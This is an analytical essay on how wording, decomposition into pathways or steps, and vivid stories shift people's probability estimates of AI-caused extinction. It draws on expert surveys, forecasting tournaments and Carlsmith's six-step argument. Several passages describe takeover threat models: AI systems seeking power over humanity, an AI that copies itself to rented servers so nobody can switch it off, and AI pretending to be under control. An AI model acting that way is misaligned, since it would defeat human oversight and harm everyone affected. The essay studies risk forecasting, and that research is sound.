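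The control wording may also have worked as a reminder. AI researchers had very likely heard of the problem by October 2023, a few months after two widely publicised open letters about AI safety. But some may have read "AI advances" and thought about ordinary technical progress, without considering what would happen if people lost control of it. In that case the general figure may be too low.

AI Impacts could test this with a "whether or not" wording like the one used for Linda: "future AI advances causing human extinction, whether or not through human inability to control them". An average answer of about 19% would suggest that the added detail acts as a reminder, while an average of about 16% would suggest that respondents made an error.

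### The December 2024 round

The median for the general wording rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in December 2024. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, so the doubled median doesn't show that researchers had become twice as worried. Across all three wordings, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% in 2024, according to Portfolio. The 2023 share was about 47%, weighting each wording by its number of answers. Because answers cluster at 5% and 10%, a shift of about four percentage points was again enough to move the median from one to the other.

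Even that shift may not mean that researchers changed their minds. Only about 10% of those invited responded in 2024, and AI Impacts believes its sample underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues used to find participants. The answers were also more than 18 months old when the report came out.

The 2024 figures don't show whether the control question still drew higher answers than the general one. The general median was 10%, so the old difference between the medians would have disappeared unless the control median also rose. The means are more informative, because if AI Impacts gave half the respondents the general wording, as in 2023, a general mean of 18.3% and an overall mean of 18.2% imply that the other two wordings averaged about 18.1%.

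That average is consistent with either the old gap or no gap. If the control mean was still 3.2 points above the general mean, it was 21.5%, and the 100-year mean was about 14.7%, close to its 2023 value. If the control and general means were equal, the 100-year mean was about 17.9%. The first case seems more likely because the second would require the 100-year mean to have risen 3.5 points in a year, but only a separate mean for the control question would show which is correct.

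### Five outcomes that share 100%

The extinction questions leave the alternative to extinction as a single possibility, but the outcome question lists four alternatives to "extremely bad" and requires respondents to assign a probability to each. According to support theory, listing the alternatives separately should make the disaster seem less likely. This could help explain why "extremely bad" had a mean probability of only 9% in 2023.

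The low figure is surprising for two reasons. People answering the outcome question must assume that machines will outperform humans at every task, which should make an AI catastrophe more likely. And any tendency to divide probability equally among the five options would move each one towards 20%, so it would raise a figure of 9%.

However, the two questions describe slightly different events. A researcher might expect AI to take permanent control of the world but treat people well. That could count as disempowerment in the extinction questions without being extremely bad, so this researcher could reasonably give a lower figure on the outcome question.

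The 2022 results are harder to explain. The outcome question had a mean of 14% that year, less than 2 points below the general extinction question, while the gap in 2023 was more than 7 points. The questions had the same form in both rounds, so the wording alone can't account for the change. Only 149 people answered the general question in 2022, so the true gap that year could have been a few points larger, but it was probably still smaller than in 2023.

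AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods that its finding is robust because four different questions got similar answers in 2023, with a median of 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because when answers cluster on round numbers, quite different sets of opinions can produce the same median. A more secure conclusion is that a majority of respondents gave at least 5% on every version. AI Impacts also points out that a 5% chance within 100 years implies at least a 5% chance over all time. The answers to the control question break the same rule, that a broader event must be at least as likely as a narrower one it includes.

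### Every task and every occupation

The wording had a much larger effect on the dates researchers gave for automation. Some respondents estimated when high-level machine intelligence would be feasible, and others estimated when "full automation of labor" would be, meaning that for every occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption. The table shows the year by which each milestone has a 50% chance in the combined forecast.

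| Round | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so by the time machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too. Yet in 2023 researchers expected machines to reach that point for tasks in 24 years and for occupations in 93.

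Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they note that only the task question, not the occupation question, told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. A war or an economic collapse could delay automation, but it would have to be both likely and long-lasting to add 69 years.

The other difference is more relevant to the effects of detail. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The most common suggestions were in computing and mathematics (91), followed by the sciences (77).

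Each example of a cause of death was another way for the event to happen, whereas full automation requires every occupation to be automated. Naming an occupation such as surgeon therefore gives people an example of how the forecast could fail, which in support theory strengthens the alternative. Asking people which occupation would be automated last should strengthen it further. This would explain why people gave a later date after the longer set of questions, although nobody can be sure that the questions caused the difference. AI Impacts could test this by asking half of the respondents about all occupations first.

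People may also have understood the two questions differently. Grace and colleagues report from testing the questions that some people may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or may think about when companies would adopt the machines despite the instructions.

The form of the answer had a large effect even when the milestone stayed the same. Half of the respondents read a probability, such as 50%, and gave the number of years until the milestone would be that likely. The other half read a number of years, usually 10, 20 or 50, and gave the probability of reaching the milestone by then. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second. AI Impacts does not know which method is more accurate, so it gives them equal weight.

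The published dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. A date such as 2116 is especially sensitive to these choices because, for people whose question stopped at 50 years, it depends on the shape of a curve well beyond any answer they gave. But AI Impacts has found a gap of more than fifty years in all four rounds, so the order of the dates is more certain than the exact dates.

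### Asking language models

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general question from the AI Impacts survey. He ran each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered. At default settings, the models' estimates had a median of 10.0% and a mean of 10.2%.

The models' answers varied far less than the researchers' did. The middle 90% of the models' answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, while the middle 90% of the researchers' answers in the 2023 survey ranged from 0% to 70%. The models had a higher median than the researchers but a lower mean because the extreme answers that raise the researchers' mean all fall outside the models' usual range.

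Kauk does not regard the agreement as 241 independent judgments, because models learn from much of the same text, including published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. The models could have picked up the 10% figure from the control question's results in 2022 and 2023, when the median was also 10%, or from many other places. They can't all have been repeating the latest AI Impacts median of 10%, because at least half of the models came out by March 2026, six months before AI Impacts published it.

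Kauk used only one prompt, in English, so his study can't show whether extra detail changes a model's answer. The prompt was detailed, however. After the survey question, Kauk asked for the most likely cause of the catastrophe and described four, with examples of each: malicious use, competition between developers or states, accidents within organisations, and loss of control over AI. The examples included AI that helps people make deadly pathogens and AI that pretends to be under control.

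The models saw this list of four causes when they gave their probability, but the researchers' question did not include it. The gap between the medians of 10% and 5% could therefore reflect the different questions as well as differences between models and people. Kauk randomised the order of the causes, which prevents the order from favouring one cause but doesn't remove the effect of having a list. Repeating the experiment without the list would show how much it affected the models' answers.

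Most models chose loss of control, the cause that the survey's control question names. It accounted for 88% of answers at default settings, and competition for 10%. Each model had to pick only the most likely cause, so the 88% is not the share of the risk that models assigned to loss of control. A model that assigned 40% of the risk to loss of control and 20% to each of the other three causes would also have chosen loss of control.

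Letting a model reason for longer did not significantly change its best estimate, although the top of the range in which it was 90% confident was 2.7 percentage points higher at maximum effort than at medium effort. More expensive models gave higher estimates. A typical model's estimate was 7.0% at a price of $0.03 per million input tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and 13.2% at $16. Price is only a rough guide to ability, and the study doesn't show whether better models know more about the danger or have absorbed different opinions about it.

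These figures don't show whether a model's probabilities are coherent, because each model judged only one event. A simple test would be to ask the same model the survey's general, control and 100-year questions in separate conversations, so that it could not see its earlier answers and make them agree. A coherent model would not give either of the other two questions a higher probability than the general one. If it gave 10% for the general question and 13% for the control question, it would be making the same error as the surveyed researchers.

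The test would need many repetitions, because a model's answer can change from one run to the next. In Kauk's data, the reliability of the estimates was 0.54 for a single run and 0.85 for the average of five, where 1 means perfect agreement between runs. The test would also need some unfamiliar hazards. A model trained on text about the AI Impacts surveys could answer 5% to the general question and 10% to the control question by repeating the published medians, in which case its answers would not show how it judges a cause and its effect.

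## AI catastrophe split into pathways and into steps

An analyst can break up the question of how likely an AI catastrophe is in two ways. She can list separate pathways to catastrophe, such as a war that AI makes worse or a system that escapes human control, and add up their probabilities. Or she can divide one pathway into successive steps, estimate how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the estimates. Pathways correspond to the "or" junctions of a fault tree, and steps to the "and" junctions.

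If people's estimates all shift slightly towards the middle of the scale, the sum of the pathways' probabilities can be too high and the product of the steps' probabilities too low. Five pathways that should each get 1% might get 3%, which raises their sum from 5% to 15%. Six steps that should each get 95% might get 85%, which lowers their product from 74% to 38%.

### Five scenarios and "other"

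In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett report which pathways researchers in AI safety and governance found most likely. They wrote to 135 people in August 2020, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, meaning the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. They then gave the probability that each of these scenarios was the one that had happened:

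- **Superintelligence:** a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to take over the world.
- **Influence-seeking systems:** training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence, and humans die out or lose all control of the future.
- **Easy-to-measure goals:** AI systems pursue targets that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some of their influence.
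- **War:** developments in AI lead to a catastrophic war between humans, or make one catastrophic.
- **Misuse:** somebody deliberately uses AI to cause a catastrophe outside such a war.
- **Other scenarios.**

The five named scenarios had means between 15% and 18%, while "other scenarios" had a mean of 25% and the highest median, 20%. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind under "other". Clarke and colleagues published only a short version of the results, which doesn't list these scenarios. They report that most had no public write-up and that the rest had been studied less than the five named ones.

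Students and mechanics assigned too little probability to the leftover branch of a pruned fault tree. These researchers assigned 25% to "other" scenarios, more than to any named one, though nobody can tell whether that was enough without a complete list. Clarke and colleagues note that almost all the scenarios except the first had become prominent only in the previous four years. If a list from 2015 had named only "superintelligence", someone with the average views of 2020 would have had to put more than 80% under "other". The fault tree experiments suggest that few people would have done so.

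Clarke and colleagues also found that 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. They suggest that respondents may have come to think other scenarios relatively more likely. Doctors similarly judged gastroenteritis less likely when they saw a longer list of diagnoses.

The survey's definition may have raised the figure for "other", because it counted any catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. In a discussion of the survey, a reader pointed out that this seems to include a nuclear war that a well-designed AI would have prevented if built in time. The researchers replied that they meant to include such cases and should have said so in the instructions. None of the five named scenarios covers such a war, so a respondent who thought of it would have had to put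 it under "other".

The means are similar, at 15% to 18%, because the researchers disagreed about which scenario was most likely. About two thirds of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Partition dependence could also produce similar means, since dividing 100% equally among six options gives each about 17%, but the individual answers were far from equal.

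Respondents had to assume that an AI catastrophe had happened, so none of this shows whether splitting raises its judged probability. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey of AI experts, still reported a lack of data on which scenarios experts find most plausible.

### Extinction cause by cause

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament comes closer to a test of additivity, because its participants judged the probability of human extinction both from several separate causes and from any cause. "Extinction" meant a world population below 5,000 by 2100. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of forecasting events a year or two ahead.

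The table gives median forecasts. The superforecasters' figures come from Hadshar's account of the AI results, written with the institute. The experts' figures come from that account, Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, and the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and the comments on it. For each cause, the experts are specialists in that risk.

| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
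|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Other natural disasters | 0.0043% | – |
| Sum of the causes | 0.47% | 4.56% |
| Any cause, as a separate question | 1% | 6% |

In both groups the whole is larger than the sum of its parts, the reverse of what happened with causes of death. (The experts' sum leaves out asteroids, volcanoes and other natural disasters, but the median for these among all participants was only about 0.005%.)

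Some of the difference could come from causes of extinction the tournament didn't ask about. But those causes would have to be more dangerous than all the listed ones together to explain the superforecasters' figures. A more likely explanation is that medians don't add up as averages do. Suppose three forecasters each give extinction a 3% chance, but one attributes all of it to AI, another to nuclear war and another to a pathogen. The median is then zero for each cause but 3% for the total.

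The scenario survey shows the same thing with real answers. The median total that respondents gave the three scenarios about AI systems with the wrong goals was 50%, although the medians for the individual scenarios add up to at most 37.5%.

Unlike medians, mean forecasts for separate causes can be added and compared with the mean for the total. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, pooled forecasts from experts and superforecasters, converted them to annual risks and left out answers of exactly zero. The mean risks from AI (0.120%), nuclear war (0.0208%) and natural disasters (0.0084%) add up to 0.149% a year, or 90% of the mean for extinction from any cause. The medians for the same three causes add up to only half of the overall median. Pathogens are missing from these sums and could easily account for the remaining tenth of the mean, so the averages give no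 clear sign of subadditivity or its opposite. A few very high forecasts dominate the averages, however, so they mostly test whether the pessimists' forecasts add up. The highest forecast, 4.04% a year, amounts to a 96% chance of extinction by 2100.

In one case, the experts' probabilities for separate causes did add up to more than their probability for the whole. The tournament also asked about catastrophes that would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The specialists' medians were 12% for AI, about 8% for nuclear war, 3% for engineered pathogens and 0.85% for natural ones. These add up to about 24%, but the median for any such catastrophe was 20%. Unlike extinction, a catastrophe of this size can happen twice in a century, so the sum can exceed the whole without any mistake. If the four risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 22%.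 The remaining gap of two points is too small to mean much, because the medians come from different groups of specialists.

Participants probably stayed fairly coherent because each of them estimated the individual causes as well as the total. Someone who has given AI 3% and nuclear war 1% can see that a total of 2% is impossible. Participants also had months to revise their answers and had to write down their reasons, unlike people who give a quick estimate for one cause of death. For dates after 2030, the scoring rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers to each question. No part of the scoring rewarded coherence directly.

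Deliberate reasoning may also explain how the forecasts could be so low. Grilo's mean forecast for natural disasters works out to at most about 0.7% by 2100, well below the 7.5% minimum that Costello and Watts's misreading account implied for causes of death.

Seeing all the questions doesn't guarantee coherent answers, however. The biorisk experts thought an engineered pathogen was 100 times as likely to cause extinction by 2100 as the superforecasters did. Yet when the institute asked how many times by 2050 a biological weapon would kill more than 100,000 people, the experts' median was zero for both states and other groups. The superforecasters' medians were 0.15 and 0.038, so they expected more attacks of this size. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for individual pathways. Or the experts may have been thinking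 of a pathway that the questions didn't cover, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. The different dates and the small number of biorisk experts (only seven answered the final question about extinction) make it hard to tell.

A coherent set of forecasts can still be wrong, and the specialists' and superforecasters' totals for extinction differ by a factor of six. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. The institute's follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that the two groups did about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which gives little reason to prefer either total.

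### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith divided a single pathway into steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The report covers catastrophes by 2070 in which AI systems seek power over humans without anyone intending it. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or political strategy; they make and carry out plans; and they understand the world well enough to see what power would do for them.

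The table's second column gives Carlsmith's probability for each step, assuming the earlier steps have happened. The other two columns are calculated from it.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | All steps so far | Chain breaks at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 13% |
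| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
| They permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5% and said he would add perhaps one or two percentage points for catastrophes that don't fit all six steps. In the online discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he wrote that low and high guesses for the steps gave results from about 0.1% to 40%, and that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. By May 2022, he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

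Several changes that a reader might each regard as minor can together double the answer. If we raise the two 65% figures to 75%, the 80% to 92% and the two 40% figures to 46%, the product is 10.4%.

People judged the scenarios about an earthquake and an invasion of Poland more probable when the scenarios included extra detail. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps prevents that mistake, because each step below 100% lowers the result.

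The last column of the table suggests why the resulting probability may be too low. Catastrophe requires all six steps, so it can be avoided at any of them, and the method asks people to judge each step separately. This divides the alternative to catastrophe into parts, which was not done for a winter without a blackout. If people slightly overestimate the chance that each step will fail to happen, they will overestimate the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe.

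### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about existential risk from AI, calls this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith discusses three ways it could arise: people may be reluctant to call any step nearly certain, they may not take the earlier steps fully into account, and the catastrophe may happen even if one of the steps does not.

Suppose an argument has six steps and a forecaster gives each of them 80%. The product is 0.8⁶, or 26%, so an outcome that seemed likely at every point ends up looking unlikely. If every step really deserved 90%, the answer should have been 53%. An error of ten points per step has cut it in half, and an error of the same size would do more damage in a longer chain. (The reluctance to give extreme figures needn't always lower the product. It could raise a step that deserves less than 50%, and Carlsmith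 put two of his steps at 40%.)

The second problem can occur even if 80% is a reasonable figure for every step considered alone. Imagine that controlling advanced AI is either hard or easy, with equal probability. If it is hard, each step has a 98% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 62% chance. The average is 80%. But the chance that all six steps happen is

½ × 0.98⁶ + ½ × 0.62⁶ = 47%

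and not 26%. Each step that happens is evidence that the problem is hard, so the next step becomes more likely. The correct conditional probabilities rise from 80% for the first step to 84% for the second and 95% for the sixth. A forecaster who keeps answering 80% has not imagined the world in which the first five steps have already happened. One commenter on Carlsmith's draft made a similar point, arguing that steps can share a cause, such as how hard and how competently people are trying to bring the outcome about, and that it is better to estimate this cause directly.

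The third problem is that a chain covers only one route:

P(catastrophe) = P(all six steps) + P(catastrophe, although some step fails)

If the steps have a joint probability of 26%, and there is a 10% chance of catastrophe whenever one of them fails, the total is 26% + 0.74 × 10%, or about 34%. Carlsmith mentions that someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, and he accepts that his product is a lower bound. In the discussion, he wrote that he didn't think such exceptions made up more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, the total would be 10%, so the extra point or two he adds for them implies a much smaller share.

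### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith agrees that these biases are possible but doesn't think they are a reason to stop dividing an argument into steps. A single estimate can hide how many things have to go wrong, and some outcomes do require many conditions. Finding a bias in one method also doesn't show that another method is better.

To check his answer, he rewrote the argument with three steps, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%. The last step, at 20%, replaced three steps from the longer version whose probabilities multiply to 25%, so merging them did not raise his estimate. He also rewrote both versions as arguments that humanity would avoid catastrophe, and got about 95%.

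These checks are weak evidence, as Carlsmith says, because he was already used to the six steps and was trying to make the versions agree. A better test would randomly assign forecasters to the short or long version. If the long version produced much lower totals, the number of steps would be affecting the answer.

One critic in the discussion objected to the conclusion more than to any particular step. He thought the world already looked headed for such a catastrophe, and a 5% estimate meant being 95% confident that it wouldn't happen. If the catastrophe really was coming, he argued, a careful study should not end up so confident that it wasn't. Carlsmith answered with the example of Bob, who has been wrong in 99 of his last 100 predictions. Bob's next prediction might be right, but we should still give it a low probability beforehand. This is a good reply to the general argument, since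 a reasonable forecast can give a low probability to an event that later happens. Whether 5% was reasonable in this case still depends on the evidence for the steps.

Another commenter, drawing on experience with forecasting, defended splitting an outcome into steps. The commenter said that people tend to overestimate how likely one dramatic event is to lead to another, such as a quarrel to a war, and that asking about each step usually corrects this. Listing pathways can also mislead, the commenter added, because several routes that each seem "not too improbable" can make an outcome look almost certain. The choice between pathways and steps may therefore depend on which mistake a forecaster is more likely to make.

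### The "unpacking fallacy"

Yudkowsky has also described his worry as an "unpacking fallacy", using "unpacking" to mean dividing an event into steps, not naming its subcases. He says that people who have learned about the conjunction error may not realise how easily they can make any event, even one that has already happened, look very improbable by turning one pathway to it into a long series of conditions.

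The Project Cyclops report, a study of the search for extraterrestrial life, illustrates the problem using the probability that a particular person exists. For you to be born, your parents had to meet, as did the parents in every earlier generation, and each child had to inherit one particular combination of chromosomes. Multiplying these probabilities gives almost zero. That figure may be right for you, but it doesn't measure how likely the human race was to continue, because other couples could have met and had different children. Similarly, a product of 5% can be a good estimate for one pathway and a bad one for AI catastrophe in general.

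A reader who searched the psychological literature in response to Yudkowsky found that the main experiments split events into alternatives, such as causes of death, rather than into steps. The experiments showed that people answer differently when a question lists the alternatives, but not which form of the question is better, so the reader was unsure whether to call this an "unpacking fallacy" or a "failure to unpack fallacy".

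That caution is justified because comparisons with medical statistics gave mixed results for separate ratings and don't show whether multiplying steps is more accurate than giving one overall estimate. Researchers could test this on ordinary events whose outcomes will be known within a year, asking some forecasters for a single probability and others for a chain of conditional probabilities, then comparing both with what happened.

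Existing surveys of AI risk are a poor substitute for such a test. The dispute over Carlsmith's draft prompted *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021), in which researchers answered two questions without breaking the risk into steps. The median answers were 20% and 30%, several times Carlsmith's 5%. But the survey asked different people, many of whom had chosen to work on AI safety because they were worried about the risk, and Carlsmith's figure covers only one kind of catastrophe before 2070. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

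A forecaster can at least check a direct estimate against an estimate for one of the steps. After the 2022 tournament, superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey gave extinction from AI by 2100 a median of 1% if artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. The same people's median without that assumption was 0.225%. According to Hadshar, the corresponding figures for AI experts were 6% and 2%. Extinction after such an arrival is only part of the total risk, so

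P(arrival by 2070) × P(extinction, if it arrives) ≤ P(extinction)

A superforecaster who gave both median answers can put the chance that such AI arrives by 2070 at no more than 0.225/1, or 22.5%. For an expert who gave both medians, the limit is a third. These limits are approximate, because the follow-up defined extinction slightly differently and the person who gave one median answer may not have given the other. But a forecaster who gives both medians and also thinks such AI will probably arrive by 2070 has to change at least one of these three estimates to be consistent.

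## Vivid accounts of AI catastrophe and the figures people give after them

A question about AI catastrophe can use a story in two ways. In the first, people judge the story itself, such as "an AI system takes over a laboratory, releases a virus and humanity dies out", instead of the general event, "AI causes human extinction". The story adds detail to the general event, like the earthquake that causes a flood, so a higher figure for the story would be an error. In the second, people read the story and then judge "AI causes human extinction". Everyone then judges the same event, and those who read the story may have learned something from it, so they can give a higher figure without breaking any rule of probability.

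Most of the research is about stories and arguments that people are given before they are asked for a probability. The best test of vividness would randomly assign people to read either a vivid or a plain account of the same route to extinction, with the same facts, and then ask everyone how likely extinction from AI is. No published experiment appears to have done this. The closest experiments measured concern instead of probability, changed the facts along with the style, or had no control group.

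### Evidence, reminders and imagery

Suppose a woman gives extinction from AI a 5% chance, reads a story in which an AI system copies itself to rented servers so that nobody can switch it off, and then gives 10%. She may have learned that computing power is easy to rent, which is new evidence. She may have known that already but never considered that an AI could use it to avoid being switched off, so the story reminded her of a possibility she had left out. Or the story may only have made extinction easier to picture. She has a reason to change her answer in the first two cases, but not in the third.

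*Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026) isolated the effect of imagery by making the information worthless. The experiment told 1,500 people about invented companies, each with some percentage of positive evaluations from analysts. Any percentage was equally likely, so the best guess without further information was 50%. Participants then saw one analyst's recommendation, either alone or with a short story that supported it. When they later learned that the recommendation and any story were about a different company, they should have gone back to 50%. Instead, their guesses stayed an average of about 1 percentage point from 50% in the direction of the recommendation if they had seen it alone, and 4.2 points if they had also seen a story.

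The effect remained when people knew from the start that the story was irrelevant, but disappeared when the researchers used more neutral stories. The story therefore had to make the company seem good or bad, and detail alone was not enough. Almost any story about human extinction would meet that condition, and may also frighten people.

A shift of about four points from 50% may correspond to a much smaller shift for an event people think unlikely. Moving from 50% to 54.2% multiplies the odds by about 1.18. If a story multiplied the odds by the same amount for someone who put the chance of extinction at 5%, their estimate would rise to 5.9%. This is only a rough guide, because guessing a company's ratings is very different from judging an unprecedented disaster.

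Separate evidence suggests that stories help people think of possibilities. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), researchers sorted the harms that participants listed into 17 kinds. Three kinds made up 79% of the control group's answers. People who read stories gave more varied answers, and people who also discussed them gave the most varied. Shannon entropy, a measure of variety, was 2.33 bits for the control group, 2.93 for the readers and 3.70 for those who discussed the stories, equivalent to about 5, 8 and 13 equally common kinds of harm. Participants didn't give probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether thinking of more harms made them judge harm more likely.

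An experiment could measure all three causes by randomly assigning people to four groups and asking them all to judge the chance of extinction from AI by any route. The averages below are invented.

| What the group reads | Average answer |
|---|---|
| An unrelated text | 10% |
| A bare list of routes to extinction | 12% |
| The list, then a plain account of one route with supporting facts | 15% |
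| The list, then a vivid account of that route with the same facts | 16% |

With these figures, reminders would account for 2 points, evidence for 3 and imagery for 1. This would not separate reminders from evidence perfectly, because a bare list gives new information to someone who has never heard of the routes on it. The researchers could also tell some readers that the author made up the vivid account without knowing anything about AI. If the account still raised those readers' answers, evidence could hardly be the reason.

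Such an experiment might also find that the story lowers the average estimate, as unlikely examples did in some unpacking experiments. People who have just read about an unlikely route to catastrophe may think of fewer likely ones.

### Vivid and plain versions of the same harm

The closest experiment on vividness is an honours project by Tabi Ward, described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*. The researchers wrote stories about harms such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had one version about an individual victim and another with statistics on the scale of the problem. They gave each of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia one story at random, and measured their concern about AI risks before and after.

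Every story raised concern, and the versions about individuals raised it more. Participants also rated those versions as more vivid. (A figure caption in the post swaps the two versions, but the text is clear.) When the researchers controlled for these ratings, the type of victim made no significant difference, so they concluded that vividness explained the effect. But people may rate a story as vivid because it worried them.

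Concern can also rise because a harm seems worse, even if it seems no more likely, as with budgets for preventing terrorism. And the two versions contained different information, because only one gave the scale of the problem. The experiment gives good evidence that stories about individuals make people more worried about AI, but it doesn't show that the stories raise the probability people give to extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that talking to the public directly about existential risk will not build the civil society movement its authors want, so it isn't about probability either.

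For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field randomly assigned texts to AI experts. One was a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and another was a *Wired* article about AI that did not discuss extinction. Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with statements such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". They became slightly more concerned on average, but Field found no significant differences between the texts' effects.

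The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. Of the 111 experts, 87 continued past the reading, or about 22 for each of the four texts. With groups of that size, comparing only the final ratings would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale. Field's comparison of each expert's ratings before and after reading was more sensitive, but it could still have missed an effect of a quarter of a point. One expert complained that the assigned text offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", so vivid writing may also make some specialists more sceptical.

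### A book talk at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026) asked for probabilities in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 and took questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same survey before and after the event.

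Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their answers, 6 lowered them and 54 gave the same answer. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and Kestin and Soares calculated the averages from the middle of each range. The median moved up by one 20-point range, to 60–80%, though the share of people who answered 40% or more rose only from 57% to 65%.

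Kestin and Soares adapted their question from the general wording that Grace and colleagues used with AI researchers, whose answers were much lower on average. But Kestin and Soares also told people to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", so the answers are conditional probabilities. Someone who gives 57% under that assumption and 10% if governments intervene, and who thinks the two cases equally likely, would put the overall risk at about 34%. The Harvard figures therefore can't be compared directly with the researchers' answers, even apart from the difference in who was asked.

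The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and the comparison leaves out half of them. Forty people answered only the first survey. If none of them would have changed their answers, the average rise among everyone who took the first survey would have been 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

The survey also had no control group, such as an audience for a talk on another subject. Some people may have raised their answers because they felt they were expected to after an hour with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. Random variation between the two answers is a less likely explanation, because it should have lowered answers about as often as it raised them.

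People who already knew the subject well changed their answers less. (The one person who had heard nothing about it before is left out of the table.)

| Knowledge of the subject before the event | People | Raised their answer | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
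| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

We would expect this pattern if people were learning from new evidence, since newcomers had the most to learn. But newcomers would also have been the least likely to have already thought of the various routes to extinction, or to have pictured them, so the pattern fits all three explanations. It does count against the idea that everybody gave in equally to social pressure.

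People who raised their probabilities also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as further evidence that these people had updated their beliefs. But an increase in confidence doesn't show whether people learned anything. Musolff and colleagues found that participants were more confident after an irrelevant story than after an irrelevant recommendation, although their guesses were further from the right answer.

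### Arguments, articles and videos

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports a much smaller rise in four informal polls of the American public. Respondents estimated how likely very advanced AI would be to cause extinction or substantial disempowerment if humanity developed it. They then read one of ten arguments for the risk, or a control text, and answered again.

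The arguments were closer to plain reasoning than to stories. One of them, which AI Impacts summarises in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, has no characters or scenes. Its claim is that humans will build AI systems with goals of their own, fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and make the systems capable enough to gain power.

In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their answers, 15% lowered them and 65% did not change them. The average rise for the ten arguments was about 1.3 points. If everyone who changed their answer had been equally likely to raise or lower it, an imbalance that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

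The control text was introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it only argued that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was among the three worst texts at raising people's estimates, yet people rated it the third most compelling. How people rated an argument was therefore a poor guide to whether it changed their minds. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%.

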